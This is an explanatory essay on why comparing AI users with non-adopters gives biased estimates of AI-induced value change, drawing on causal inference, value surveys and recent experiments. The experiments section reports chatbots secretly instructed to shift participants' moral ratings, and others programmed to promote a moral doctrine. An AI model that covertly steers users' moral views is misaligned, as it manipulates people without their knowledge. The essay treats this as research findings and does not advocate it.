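# Selection bias when people who avoid AI are used as a comparison group for value change

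## What a comparison with non-adopters is meant to show

People consult AI assistants such as ChatGPT about work, politics and private decisions, and researchers have begun to ask whether regular use changes what people value. To answer that, they need to know how users' values would have developed without AI, which nobody can observe. A comparison with people who do not use AI is meant to provide an estimate. However, users and non-users also differ in age, schooling, religion, health and much else that shapes values, so AI may explain little or none of the gap between the two groups. Selection bias is the part of the gap that would exist even if nobody used AI.

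An adopter knowingly uses AI assistants, and a non-adopter does not. Surveys can use different cut-offs for this. Someone who tried a chatbot once in 2023 is an adopter if the question is "have you ever used one?" and a non-adopter if it is "do you use one every week?", so a finding about non-adopters is hard to interpret without knowing the cut-off. Non-adopters also have different reasons for not using AI. Principled refusers could use it but decline on moral, political or religious grounds. Excluded non-adopters lack the access, skill, money or good health to use it. Others have never seen the need.

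### Values and how surveys measure them

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed the most widely used theory of values. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, Schwartz (2003) defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. This breadth separates a value from an opinion. Schwartz gives the example of a well-known survey index that classifies people as "materialists" or "post-materialists" based on their national priorities. Replacing the option "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs" changes who counts as a materialist, depending on whether people are more worried about inflation or unemployment at the time. Likewise, an adopter who comes to favor lighter regulation of AI has changed an opinion. A change in values would also have to appear at work, at home and when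 voting.

Schwartz distinguishes ten values: power, achievement, hedonism (pleasure), stimulation (novelty and excitement), self-direction (independent thought and action), universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature), benevolence (the welfare of people close by), tradition, conformity and security. He arranges them in a circle, where neighbouring values share a motivation and opposite values conflict, since most choices serve some goals at the expense of others. The circle has two axes: openness to change (self-direction, stimulation) versus conservation (tradition, conformity, security), and self-enhancement (power, achievement) versus self-transcendence (universalism, benevolence). Hedonism falls between openness to change and self-enhancement. Researchers have found this structure in samples from 67 countries.

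Schwartz and colleagues developed the Portrait Values Questionnaire to measure the ten values without mentioning values to respondents. Respondents read short descriptions of people, such as someone who likes to think up new ideas and do things in an original way, and rate how much each person is like them by ticking one of six boxes, from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". Researchers convert the answers to numbers, often with 6 for the closest likeness and 1 for none, as in *Domains of Everyday Creativity and Personal Values*. Some people say that almost everyone described is like them, so Schwartz recommends correcting for each respondent's average answer. The corrected score measures how important a value is to that person relative to their other values.

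The questionnaire is good enough for comparing groups but rather rough for following one person. When students filled it in twice, two or six weeks apart, their two scores on each value correlated at between 0.62 and 0.88, so part of any change between two sittings is noise. Tracking Europeans' values through the spread of AI is more awkward still, because the European Social Survey replaced the 21-item version it had used since its first round with a new 20-item scale in its 2025–26 round. Sommer, Dorer and colleagues (2025), in *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes*, warn that old and new scores are not directly comparable.

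### What would count as drift

Some researchers use "value drift" to mean a before-and-after difference. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), a study of personas that language models play in simulated conversations, counts a persona as having drifted if its overall position differs from its position in the first two conversations. By the strict version of that test, 1.9% of personas drifted with the most stable model and 6.4% with the least stable. This measure is workable there because nothing outside the simulation can change a simulated persona.

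An adopter whose values changed between 2022 and 2026 would probably have changed somewhat without AI, because people grow older, change jobs, have children and live through recessions. In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) used two long German panels (surveys that return to the same people) and found that values keep developing in adulthood, though more slowly than earlier in life. In *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024) cite earlier research that linked value change to the COVID-19 pandemic, terrorist attacks, the 2008 financial crisis, migration and child-rearing.

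AI-induced value drift is the difference between how a person's values change with AI and how the same person's values would have changed without it. Because this comparison is counterfactual, AI can affect a person whose values show no change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) suggests on theoretical grounds that an assistant that learns only from a user's past preferences may keep the user's values as they are and interfere with the experiences through which people grow. If a twenty-year-old would have come to care less about excitement, and AI use prevents it, a before-and-after measure misses the effect because it shows no change.

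Researchers look for non-adopters because they want to know what years of daily AI use do to the ordering of someone's values, and two studies of brief use don't settle this. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a conversation of at most ten minutes with a language model moved people's reported priorities toward personal focus by 0.31 to 0.43 scale points, compared with a non-interactive AI condition. This effect is causal, but the study describes it as temporary, and values are supposed to be lasting goals. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports shifts in moral judgments that had, if anything, grown two weeks later, but a judgment in one moral domain is narrower than a goal that guides choices everywhere.

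### Two outcomes for every person

The standard way to define "would have happened" precisely goes back to the statistician Donald Rubin. Holland (1986) presents its simplest form in *Statistics and Causal Inference*. Each person has two potential outcomes. Y(1) is the score a person would have on some date after using AI, and Y(0) is the score the same person would have on the same date after not using it. The effect of AI on that person is Y(1) − Y(0).

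Researchers see only Y(1) for an adopter and only Y(0) for a non-adopter, so they never see both outcomes for the same person. Holland calls this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. In most settings it prevents researchers from measuring individual effects, but adopters can still provide information about average Y(1), and non-adopters about average Y(0). Whether this works depends on assumptions about how people ended up in each group, and Holland stresses that the data usually cannot test them.

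In Holland's account, an effect is always relative to some alternative, so Y(0) depends on what "without AI" means: asking a search engine, a friend, a priest or nobody. These could leave a person with different values. Y(0) is also complicated by interference, which is the term Hernán and Robins (2020) use in *Causal Inference* when one person's outcome depends on what other people receive. Their examples are contagious disease and educational programmes. AI may be another case. *Boosting metacognition in entangled human-AI interaction to navigate cognitive-behavioral drift* (2026) points out that adopters in a small group can influence people who never use AI. If a non-adopter has been influenced in this way, their score today is not the score they would have in a world without AI. The algebra is simplest if this influence is assumed to be zero.

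### Splitting the observed gap

Let A = 1 stand for adopters and A = 0 for non-adopters, and let E[ … | A = 1] mean "the average among adopters". A survey delivers this:

observed gap = E[Y(1) | A = 1] − E[Y(0) | A = 0]

Now subtract and add back the same quantity, E[Y(0) | A = 1], which is the average score adopters would have had without AI. The total stays the same, but it falls into two pieces:

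observed gap = { E[Y(1) | A = 1] − E[Y(0) | A = 1] } + { E[Y(0) | A = 1] − E[Y(0) | A = 0] }

The first bracket is the effect of AI on adopters (the average treatment effect on the treated), which compares the same people with and without AI. The second bracket is selection bias, the difference between adopters and non-adopters if neither group used AI. Holland calls the observed gap the "prima facie causal effect" and derives the split for the special case in which the cause has the same effect on everyone. The split also holds when effects vary, and the first bracket is then their average over the people who adopted.

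In an invented example, adopters average 4.6 for self-direction on the six-point scale and non-adopters average 4.0, so the observed gap is 0.6. Assume that both groups use the answer boxes in the same way, and that adopters would have averaged 4.5 had they never used AI. Then the effect of AI use on adopters is 4.6 − 4.5 = 0.1, and selection bias is 4.5 − 4.0 = 0.5, which is five-sixths of the observed gap.

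Among the Israeli students in Schwartz's chapter, the standard deviations of the ten value scores (a measure of how widely people differ) ranged from about 0.8 to 1.2 points. A gap of 0.6 points is half to three-quarters of a standard deviation, which most psychologists would find impressive, while an effect of 0.1 is about a tenth of one.

The survey can't show that adopters would have scored 4.5 without AI. If the true figure were 4.0, AI would account for the whole gap. If it were 4.8, AI would have lowered adopters' self-direction by 0.2, even though they score 0.6 higher than non-adopters in the survey. Selection can also hide an effect completely, since the two groups may have the same average only because AI raised adopters' scores. A larger sample would give a more precise estimate of the 0.6 gap but wouldn't show how much of it AI caused.

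Random assignment removes the second bracket. If a coin toss decides who uses AI, the two groups would have had the same scores without AI, apart from chance. Rubin (1974), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies*, recommended randomization wherever possible and defended carefully controlled nonrandomized data as a reasonable alternative where it is not. Anyone is unlikely to randomly assign people to ten years of AI use, so nonrandomized data matter a good deal for studying slow changes in values.

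### Whose values, and compared with what

An average effect is defined for a particular population, and Hernán and Robins insist on naming that population. "Does AI change people's values?" can mean three different questions, and the same non-adopters are more useful for answering some than others.

The effect on adopters is the difference AI has made to the people who use it. Measuring it requires the average score adopters would have had without AI (4.5 in the example), which can't be observed. Non-adopters can be used to estimate that score only if they resemble adopters in everything else that affects it, and only if every kind of adopter has comparable non-adopters (the condition of overlap). For example, a retired farmer without broadband is a poor guide to how a young programmer's values would have developed without AI.

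A government that plans to put AI assistants in every school or clinic may care more about how AI would affect people who do not yet use it. Estimating that effect requires non-adopters' average score *with* AI, which is missing. The natural substitutes are the scores of adopters who resemble them, or of non-adopters who agree to try AI in an experiment. If the non-adopters in the example would average 4.3 with AI, the effect on them would be 0.3, three times the effect on adopters. The question is also a little strange for principled refusers, because Holland's framework requires that each person could have been in either condition. Someone who would use AI only after giving up a conviction would have changed values before using it, so it is unclear what Y(1) refers to for them.

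A third question is how a society's values today differ from what they would have been if AI assistants had never arrived. Suppose 60% of people in the example are adopters. The population average is 0.6 × 4.6 + 0.4 × 4.0 = 4.36, and without AI it would have been 0.6 × 4.5 + 0.4 × 4.0 = 4.30, a difference of 0.06. This calculation again assumes that AI has not affected non-adopters. If it has influenced them through colleagues, schools and newspapers, they cannot show what values would have been without it, however closely they resemble adopters. Researchers would then need another comparison group, such as people from an earlier period or from a place that AI reached late.

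### Gaps in levels and gaps in change

So far the comparison has used scores from a single date, so it measures a gap in levels. Since drift is a change in values, it seems better to ask whether adopters' values changed more than non-adopters' did. This removes the effect of any difference between the groups that was there at the start and stays constant, which is one large source of bias.

Suppose researchers had also surveyed the people in the example before AI assistants appeared, when the future adopters averaged 4.3 and the future non-adopters 3.9. Adopters then rose by 0.3 and non-adopters by 0.1, so the gap in change is 0.2. This is closer to the true effect of 0.1 than the gap in levels was, and still double it. The reason is that adopters would have risen from 4.3 to 4.5 without AI, by 0.2, while non-adopters rose by 0.1. The split from before applies again, with changes in place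 of levels:

gap in change = effect on adopters + (adopters' change without AI − non-adopters' change without AI)

The bracket vanishes if both groups would have changed by the same amount without AI, the assumption of parallel trends.

Groups sometimes differ in their level of a value but not in how it changes, and sometimes in both. A Dutch panel that ended before ChatGPT was released shows both patterns. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 people from 2008 to 2020 and compared generations. Millennials, born from 1980 to 1992, put more weight on hedonism than the oldest generation, by about 0.55 points on the study's scale, and the difference held steady for twelve years. They also started almost a point higher on stimulation, but then fell by about 0.05 points a year relative to the oldest group, or roughly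 0.65 points over the whole period.

Suppose a technology launched in 2008 had no effect on anyone, and that Millennials adopted it while the oldest generation did not. A comparison of changes would correctly find almost no effect on hedonism, but it would also find a 0.65-point drop in stimulation that the technology did not cause. The exact figure is somewhat uncertain, because the study measured stimulation with a single question and included only 106 Millennials. Smallenbroek and Stanciu, who used 10,860 people from the same panel and built their scales differently, report few differences between birth cohorts. But they too find that values change faster at younger ages, which is enough to bias the comparison whenever adopters are younger than non-adopters.

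### Confounding as a diagram

Causal diagrams help to show where selection bias comes from. An arrow from one thing to another means that the first influences the second. In a diagram of religiosity, AI use, and the importance a person gives to tradition, the arrow from AI use to tradition is the effect that researchers want to measure. Religiosity has an arrow to tradition and another to AI use, since religious people may be more wary of AI. AI use and tradition are therefore connected both directly and through religiosity, and a raw comparison of adopters with non-adopters mixes the two connections.

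Religiosity is a confounder here because it influences both adoption and the value in question. Comparing adopters and non-adopters who are equally religious removes this source of bias, and if nothing else biases the comparison, the remaining difference in the value is the effect of adoption. A realistic causal diagram would include many more factors, such as age, education, health, occupation and trust in institutions, and some of them are hard to measure.

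Age and religiosity are clearly related to values. Among 200 Israelis in Schwartz's chapter, religiosity correlated at 0.48 with the importance of tradition. Among nearly 5,900 Italians, age correlated at 0.26 with tradition and at −0.35 with hedonism. Wherever older and more religious people are slower to take up AI, non-adopters will care more about tradition and less about pleasure, even if AI has no effect on values. Schwartz observes that anything correlated with one value tends to correlate similarly with neighbouring values on the circle and in the opposite direction with the values across from it. If adopters score higher on every openness value and lower on every conservation value, the pattern could therefore come from an effect of AI or from a difference in age.

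People's values may influence whether they adopt a technology. Schwartz's chapter gives an example from the early days of mobile phones, when a third of a representative Italian sample used one. Users gave more importance than non-users to stimulation, hedonism, self-direction and achievement, and less to tradition, all with effect sizes above 0.25. Schwartz had predicted these differences, reasoning that phones were then an exciting novelty and would appeal to people who already held such values. That explanation is plausible, but a survey from a single date would have shown the same differences if phones had changed their owners' values.

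Which variables researchers can safely hold equal also depends on timing. Holland distinguishes variables whose values are set before exposure to a cause from those set afterwards, which the cause may have changed. Religiosity in 2021 can confound the effect of later AI use, but by 2026 it may partly result from several years of using a chatbot. Comparing equally religious people in 2026 could then remove some of the effect along with the bias.

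Selection into AI use is a separate problem from selection into the survey sample. The second arises when, for example, people with strong social values are more likely to stay in a panel, as Smallenbroek and Stanciu suspect. Hernán and Robins use the term "selection bias" only for such distortions of the sample, and treat self-selection into a treatment as confounding.

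## Experiments on whether talking to AI changes values

Since 2023, researchers have run several experiments on chatbot conversations, using random assignment to remove selection bias. They usually express an effect as d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

### Chatbots that give no advice

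Of the experiments that measure values in Schwartz's sense, *Deflecting the Value Compass* is the closest to ordinary AI use. Its 200 US participants read three real dilemmas in turn and wrote advice for the person facing each. In one, someone had to decide whether to take a better-paid job in another city or stay where their partner liked living. Before writing about the second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers had told the models to act as a "thinking partner" and not to recommend an action or argue for any value. The other 50 participants read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations already in the dilemma.

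After each dilemma, everyone answered 19 questions from a newer version of Schwartz's questionnaire, with different questions each time. The main outcome was personal focus, which compares the two groups of values that serve a person's own interests with the two that concern relations with others:

personal focus = (4 × openness to change + 3 × self-enhancement) / 7 − (5 × conservation + 5 × self-transcendence) / 10

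The scores are weighted by the number of questions and corrected for each person's average answer. Relative to the readers, personal focus rose by 0.43 points after a conversation with ChatGPT (d = 0.51), 0.38 after Claude (d = 0.46) and 0.31 after Gemini (d = 0.37). Self-enhancement accounted for most of these increases. Nobody used AI for the third dilemma, and by then the differences from the readers had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08. The session took about half an hour.

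A short conversation can change people's answers to a values questionnaire even when the chatbot is meant to stay neutral. It is more doubtful that the conversation changed their values. The researchers distinguish a person's underlying ordering of values, which usually changes over years, from the values that are active during a particular judgment, and they interpret their result as a change in the active values. The readers had also encountered AI, so the experiment doesn't show how people would have answered without any exposure to it. Those who had a conversation also spent a median of 3.7 minutes longer on that part of the session, so some of the shift may come from thinking about the dilemma for longer.

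The study could also have missed a small lasting effect. With 50 people in each group, it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.37 points or more between two chatbots. An effect of 0.1 points, as in the invented example of adopters' self-direction, would have been far too small to detect.

### Chatbots told to change moral judgments

Other experiments used chatbots meant to persuade. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, 53 young adults in Hong Kong rated eight events, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). They discussed four of the events for five minutes each with a chatbot that, without their knowledge, was instructed to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. After rating the other four events, they chatted about neutral topics, such as whether they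 preferred cats or dogs. They rated each event again straight after the chat, and 47 of them rated the events once more about two weeks later.

Where the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98, and was 6.81 at the follow-up. Where it argued for strictness, as it did with only 26 of the people who completed the follow-up, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44, and was 4.67 at the follow-up. Ratings of the undiscussed events hardly changed at first (5.58 to 5.55), then fell to 5.38. The study reports before-and-after effects of d = 0.74 to 1.58 immediately, and larger effects two weeks later.

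These figures probably overstate the effect of persuasion. Even without persuasion, unusually high ratings tend to be followed by lower ones, and unusually low ratings by higher ones. The chatbot always pushed ratings in the same direction as this regression to the mean. The researchers checked for it using undiscussed events that had also started above 5. Ratings of those events did not fall significantly in the first session, which supports an immediate effect of persuasion, but they did fall over the next two weeks. Ratings of the discussed events stayed where they were, which the researchers take as a sign that persuasion lasted. However, this also means that the gap between ratings of the discussed and undiscussed events narrowed.

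Directly comparing discussed with undiscussed events gives much smaller effects, d = 0.18 immediately and 0.41 after two weeks. Even the 0.41 may be too high, because its index counts any movement toward the middle as successful persuasion for discussed events, while rises and falls cancel out for undiscussed ones.

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by randomly assigning people to one of two chatbots they had built. One reasoned from moral rules (deontology) and the other from the best overall outcome (utilitarianism). In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with their assigned chatbot and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 alone again.

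Each dilemma describes a harmful act. In ten of them the harm brings a greater benefit, so the two principles conflict. In the other ten it does not, and both principles reject it. Let I be the share of harmful acts a person rejects when the principles conflict, and C the share they reject when the principles agree. The method then calculates two scores:

utilitarian inclination U = C − I

deontological inclination D = I / (1 − U)

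A person who rejects nine of ten harmful acts when the principles agree and five of ten when they conflict has U = 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and D = 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83. The two scores can therefore change separately, and a simple count of "utilitarian" answers could not distinguish those changes.

Immediately after the conversations, the group with the rule-based chatbot scored higher on deontological inclination (d = 0.90), and the group with the outcome-based chatbot scored higher on utilitarian inclination (d = 0.98). Two weeks later, these differences had fallen to 0.53 and 0.73. Both sets of figures compare the two chatbot groups with each other. A second experiment, with 274 Americans, added a group that judged the dilemmas without AI. Compared with that group, the rule-based chatbot raised deontological inclination by d = 0.77, and the outcome-based one raised utilitarian inclination by d = 0.67.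 These experiments are the best evidence so far that AI can change moral judgments for more than a day, although the two-week result comes from the first experiment, in which every group used AI.

The follow-up used the same 20 dilemmas that people had discussed, so some may have remembered their verdicts. There is some evidence that the change spread to other topics. In the second experiment, participants also rated 11 policies they had not discussed with the chatbots, including mandatory vaccination and compulsory military service. Lyu and colleagues estimate that the rule-based chatbot reduced agreement with ten of them by strengthening participants' deontological inclination. Random assignment alone does not justify that estimate, because participants were not randomly assigned a level of deontological inclination and they rated the policies in the same session.

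These experiments show what a company or government could do if it tried to influence users. Most people who ask a chatbot to fix an email aren't using one set up to promote a moral doctrine, so ordinary use might have weaker effects, or effects in no consistent direction.

### Changes in attitudes and preferences

For *Rage Against the Machine* (2024), Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia gave 1,041 working-age adults in the UK three everyday office-style tasks in July 2023, such as improving a badly written email. They randomly encouraged some participants to use ChatGPT and told the others not to. Afterwards, 49% of those told not to use it agreed that AI poses a serious threat to humanity, compared with about 39% of those encouraged to use it. The share who expected people like them to benefit from AI was 62% in the first group and about 71% in the second.

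Those are opinions rather than values, but they matter for comparisons with non-adopters. Adopters view AI more favorably partly because they use it, so controlling for that view is as risky as controlling for religiosity measured after years of chatbot use.

The group encouraged to use ChatGPT also placed itself 0.33 points (about 0.15 standard deviations) further left on a political scale from 0 to 10. This measure is a little closer to values, but Haslberger and colleagues doubt that half an hour of use changed anyone's basic ideology. The political question came after questions about social policy, and people who had just supported government training programs may have wanted to sound consistent.

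Every participant already had a ChatGPT account. The survey company YouGov found them by questioning 34,211 people, of whom 28,087 had never used ChatGPT. The experiment therefore estimates the effect of another session on people who had already signed up, not on non-adopters. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, show why that could matter. They asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then assigned partners at random regardless of the answer. Across two experiments with 944 people in total, those who preferred AI rated the conversation better if they got an AI than if they got a human. Those who preferred a human found AI no more empathic or enjoyable than a human, though they were somewhat more satisfied with it.

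Effects measured among people who want to use AI may therefore poorly predict the effects on people who don't. Even the participants who preferred a human had joined a study in which they might talk to a chatbot, and someone who refuses to use AI on principle probably wouldn't do that.

The same experiments show that the apparent effect of AI depends heavily on what the comparison group does instead. Afterwards, 70.1% of people who had talked to AI said they would choose AI for a future conversation, against 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. Much of this difference seems to come from people becoming more open to human strangers after talking to one, since 70% of participants in one experiment and 63% in the other had preferred AI at the start.

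### Selection inside a randomized trial

Selection bias can return even after random assignment, as a trial with 981 people shows. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. The trial measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it. It did not measure values, but the same selection problem applies to studies that do.

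In the revised version of the study, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects of the assigned conditions. Participants chose how long to talk to the chatbot, and their average daily use ranged from about 1 minute to nearly 28. They found that heavier users ended the month lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable, even after adjusting for each person's starting levels.

Participants chose how long they spent with the chatbot. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have talked to it more as a result, and would have been lonelier at the end of the month regardless of how much they used it. Adjusting for loneliness on the first day cannot remove that difference, because the breakup came later. A researcher with only a survey of heavy and light users would have found the same pattern and had no randomized comparison to check it against.

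The first version of the study, from March 2025, did report differences between conditions. For example, people using voice were slightly less lonely than people using text when the analysis held daily minutes equal. But the assigned condition also affected daily minutes. Text users averaged 4.35 a day and users of the expressive voice 6.16. A text user who spent six minutes a day was therefore keener than most text users, while an expressive-voice user who spent the same time was about average. Comparing the two reintroduces the kind of selection that random assignment had removed.

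The trial by Fang and colleagues doesn't show that heavy use is harmless. Everyone in it used a chatbot, so comparing the conditions could not reveal an effect they all shared. The researchers note that loneliness fell slightly overall, but that without an AI-free group they can't rule out other causes, such as holidays or the season.

The assigned topic did affect preferences. Using data from the same trial, Shi and colleagues found that people became more inclined to discuss personal matters with AI and less inclined to discuss them with humans, but only when the month's conversations had become personal. The effect of these conversations on broader values remains unmeasured.

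### Why non-adopters still look attractive

The table gathers the effects that come closest to changes in values. They are not interchangeable, because the comparisons and outcomes differ.

| Experiment | People | Comparison | Outcome | Effect straight after | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Deflecting the Value Compass* | 200 | Conversation with AI or reading AI text | Personal focus | d = 0.37 to 0.51 | None detected one task later |
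| *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* | 53 | Discussed or undiscussed events | Moral ratings | d = 0.18 | d = 0.41 after two weeks |
| Lyu and colleagues, first experiment | 124 | Rule-based or outcome-based chatbot | Moral inclinations | d = 0.90 and 0.98 | d = 0.53 and 0.73 after two weeks |
| Lyu and colleagues, second experiment | 274 | Chatbot or no AI | Inclination the chatbot promoted | d = 0.67 and 0.77 | Not measured |
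| Haslberger and colleagues | 1,041 | ChatGPT encouraged or ruled out | Left–right position | About 0.15 standard deviations | Not measured |

We can't estimate the effect of five years of daily use by multiplying these numbers. Small shifts might add up, or they might fade each time, as personal focus did. People might also become harder to influence as they get used to chatbots. Even a temporary shift could distort a survey, since someone who consults AI all day may fill in the questionnaire soon after a conversation.

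Most of these participants had also used AI before the experiments began. The Hong Kong group had used generative AI for an average of 26 months, and nearly half of the people in the month-long trial already used ChatGPT by text at least a few times a week. The experiments therefore mostly measure how additional use affects existing users. If values change most in the first few months of use, those changes may have happened before anyone measured these participants' values.

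A better trial would start with people who have never used AI, give it to half of them and follow everyone for years. It would have to be large, because a simple comparison of two groups needs about 1,570 people in each for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.1, compared with about 63 for d = 0.5. The control group would also have to avoid AI for years while their colleagues and classmates used it, which is hardly practical. Researchers can instead pay people to give up AI for a few weeks, or randomly encourage some to start using it.

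Non-adopters have already gone years without AI, and researchers didn't have to pay them to do it. Large surveys ask thousands of people about their values, and adding a question about AI use costs little. Comparing users with non-adopters therefore gives researchers larger samples and longer time spans than experiments do, but without random assignment. If years of ordinary AI use had an effect of 0.1, a selection gap as large as the differences between early mobile-phone users and non-users in Schwartz's Italian sample would be more than twice that effect.

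## Surveys of who does not use AI and why

About half of US adults could serve as the comparison group. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, in which 51% said they do not use chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot.

Non-use of chatbots rises with age, from 34% of people aged 18 to 29 to 39% at 30 to 49, 58% at 50 to 64 and 77% at 65 and over. Among people with lower family incomes, 59% don't use chatbots, compared with 34% of those with upper incomes. Non-use is 29% among Asian Americans and between 50% and 54% among White, Black and Hispanic Americans, a difference that remains after adjusting for gender, age, income and education. The rates for Republicans and Democrats are within a percentage point of each other.

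### Where surveys draw the line

Pew counted 33% of adults as chatbot users in August 2024 and 49% in February 2026, but it changed the question in between. In 2024 it asked only people who had heard of chatbots whether they had ever used one. In 2026 it asked everyone whether they ever use one, so people who had tried a chatbot and quit now count as non-adopters. The share of people who have ever used a chatbot has therefore probably grown by more than 16 points.

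The published answers don't show how many people quit using AI. Quitters complicate a comparison group because AI may already have influenced them a little, and they may have stopped for reasons connected with their values.

Occasional users are a larger group. In Pew's survey, 24% of adults use chatbots daily, 10% several times a week and 15% less often. A researcher might define adopters as daily users, since a few questions a month seem unlikely to change anyone's values. That would put about half of Pew's users in the comparison group. If light use does affect values, the study would then underestimate AI's effect.

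*Attention to Non-Adopters* (2025), a study of what non-adopters might want from language models, compared daily users with people who use the models every few months or never. In Gallup's *Gen Z's AI Adoption Steady, but Skepticism Climbs*, a 2026 survey of 1,572 Americans aged 14 to 29, 19% never use generative AI and another 20% use it every few months. The share of non-adopters is therefore 39% if infrequent users are included and 19% if they are not.

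### Gaps in education, gender and personality

*Gaps in large language model awareness, usage, and perceptions* (Angrisani, Casanova and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed picture of how American users and non-users differ. It is based on a representative panel of 12,224 US residents, surveyed in two waves a year apart. Men, younger people, college graduates, Democrats, people with higher incomes and those in analytical occupations were more likely to use language models, as were people with above-average cognitive ability, internet skills and openness to experience. The gaps did not appear to be shrinking, and many seemed to be growing.

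Other surveys give partly different results. Pew Research Center's *The Gender Gap in AI* (2026) reports that 39% of men and 28% of women said in 2024 that they had used a chatbot, while 50% of men and 47% of women said in 2026 that they use one. Men are still more likely to use one every day (27% against 20%), so whether the gap has closed depends on how often someone must use a chatbot to count as a user. The change in the question, from having used a chatbot to using one, may also have narrowed the gap if more men than women had tried a chatbot and quit. On education, NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2025) describes use as expanding across all levels, but the gap between levels could still be growing. For example, if use rises from 20% to 30% in one group and from 40% to 60% in another, the gap grows from 20 points to 30.

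The finding about openness to experience is the most troublesome for research on values. This personality trait includes curiosity and interest in new ideas, so it overlaps heavily with the values of self-direction and stimulation. If people high in openness adopt AI first, adopters would score higher on those two values even if AI had no effect on values. Most surveys of AI use record age, gender, education and income but not personality, so adjusting for everything they record would still leave this difference.

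### The reasons non-users give

*Why don't people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) lists the reasons given by non-users in Pew's survey. Pew offered them five reasons and asked whether each was a major reason, a minor reason or not a reason. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* covers a similar topic, with figures for 2025. According to Our World in Data (2026), the Eurostat survey reached around 330,000 people aged 16 to 74 and asked about the previous three months. Spain's statistical office, INE, has also published national figures.

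| Reason for not using AI | US: major reason | EU: main reason | Spain: any reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interest or no need | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| Privacy or security | 54% | 7% | 44% |
| Doesn't know how | 29% | 14% | 43% |
| Distrusts the accuracy | 45% | Not an option | Not an option |
| Didn't know the tools existed | Not an option | 9% | 25% |
| Fear of being judged | 3% | Not an option | Not an option |

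Lack of interest or need is the most common reason in every survey. The other figures depend a good deal on survey design. Privacy looks trivial in the EU as a whole and important in Spain, probably in large part because Spaniards could give several reasons, and their answers add up to more than 200%. Pew's non-users gave an average of 1.9 major reasons each. Someone who distrusts chatbots, worries about privacy and doesn't know how to use a chatbot belongs in three rows of the table, so these percentages are not simply the sizes of separate groups.

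None of these surveys can count people who refuse AI on principle. Pew's list of reasons for not using AI includes no moral, political or religious ones. *Individuals – reasons for not using generative AI tools*, a data page from the EU's gender equality institute (EIGE), shows that the EU's list doesn't either. Europeans who object on principle can only choose "other", along with everyone else whose reason isn't listed. In Spain, 28% of non-users chose "other", a group that could include many principled refusers or hardly any.

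"Not interested" may also cover several different reasons for not using AI. *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,906 Italian speakers, of whom 373 had not used a chatbot in the past year. It classified 40.5% of these non-users as lacking knowledge or skill and 59.5% as deliberate non-users, a group that included both people who preferred not to use chatbots and people who saw no use for them. Of those who lacked knowledge or skill, 70% said that help with understanding and using chatbots might persuade them to start, while 32% of the deliberate non-users had no interest in ever using one. The survey was open to anyone who saw it, and 69% of respondents were graduates, so the split may differ among Italians in general.

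### Four kinds of non-adopter

For a study of values, it helps to sort non-adopters into those who are excluded from using AI, those who are uninterested, those who refuse it on principle, and those whose community restricts it. Each group would differ from adopters in its own way even if AI had never been invented.

Excluded non-adopters tend to be older and poorer, and may also be less healthy and more isolated. In Pew's survey, 13% of adults had heard nothing about chatbots. The share was 30% among those 65 and over, 20% among those with lower incomes and 4% among those with upper incomes. *AI 챗봇 안 쓰는 미국 성인 51%, 거절인가 밀려남인가* (Lee, 2026) describes a South Korean government survey of 50,750 people in which about a quarter of non-users in their sixties, and a similar share of those over seventy, said they did not know how to use generative AI. *Health equity and public acceptance of large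 language models in healthcare* reports that, among 35,861 Chinese adults surveyed, those who were older, chronically ill, short of money or lonely were less willing to accept language models in healthcare. That study measured acceptance rather than use, but the same people probably use chatbots less.

Older people generally care more about tradition and less about pleasure, and people with little money or poor health have good reason to care about security. Comparing AI users with excluded non-adopters would therefore make AI seem to weaken concern for tradition and security and strengthen concern for pleasure. Surveys probably miss many of these non-adopters. Pew's panel leaves out residents of institutions such as nursing homes, 96% of its respondents answered online, and the EU survey excludes people over 74.

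Uninterested people are probably the largest group of non-users, and their reasons vary. Some have little appetite for novelty, which would bias a comparison toward finding that AI use makes people value stimulation and self-direction more. Others have jobs where a chatbot is of little use. A roofer and an accountant may differ in schooling and income but be equally fond of new ideas, so the bias from this second group is probably smaller.

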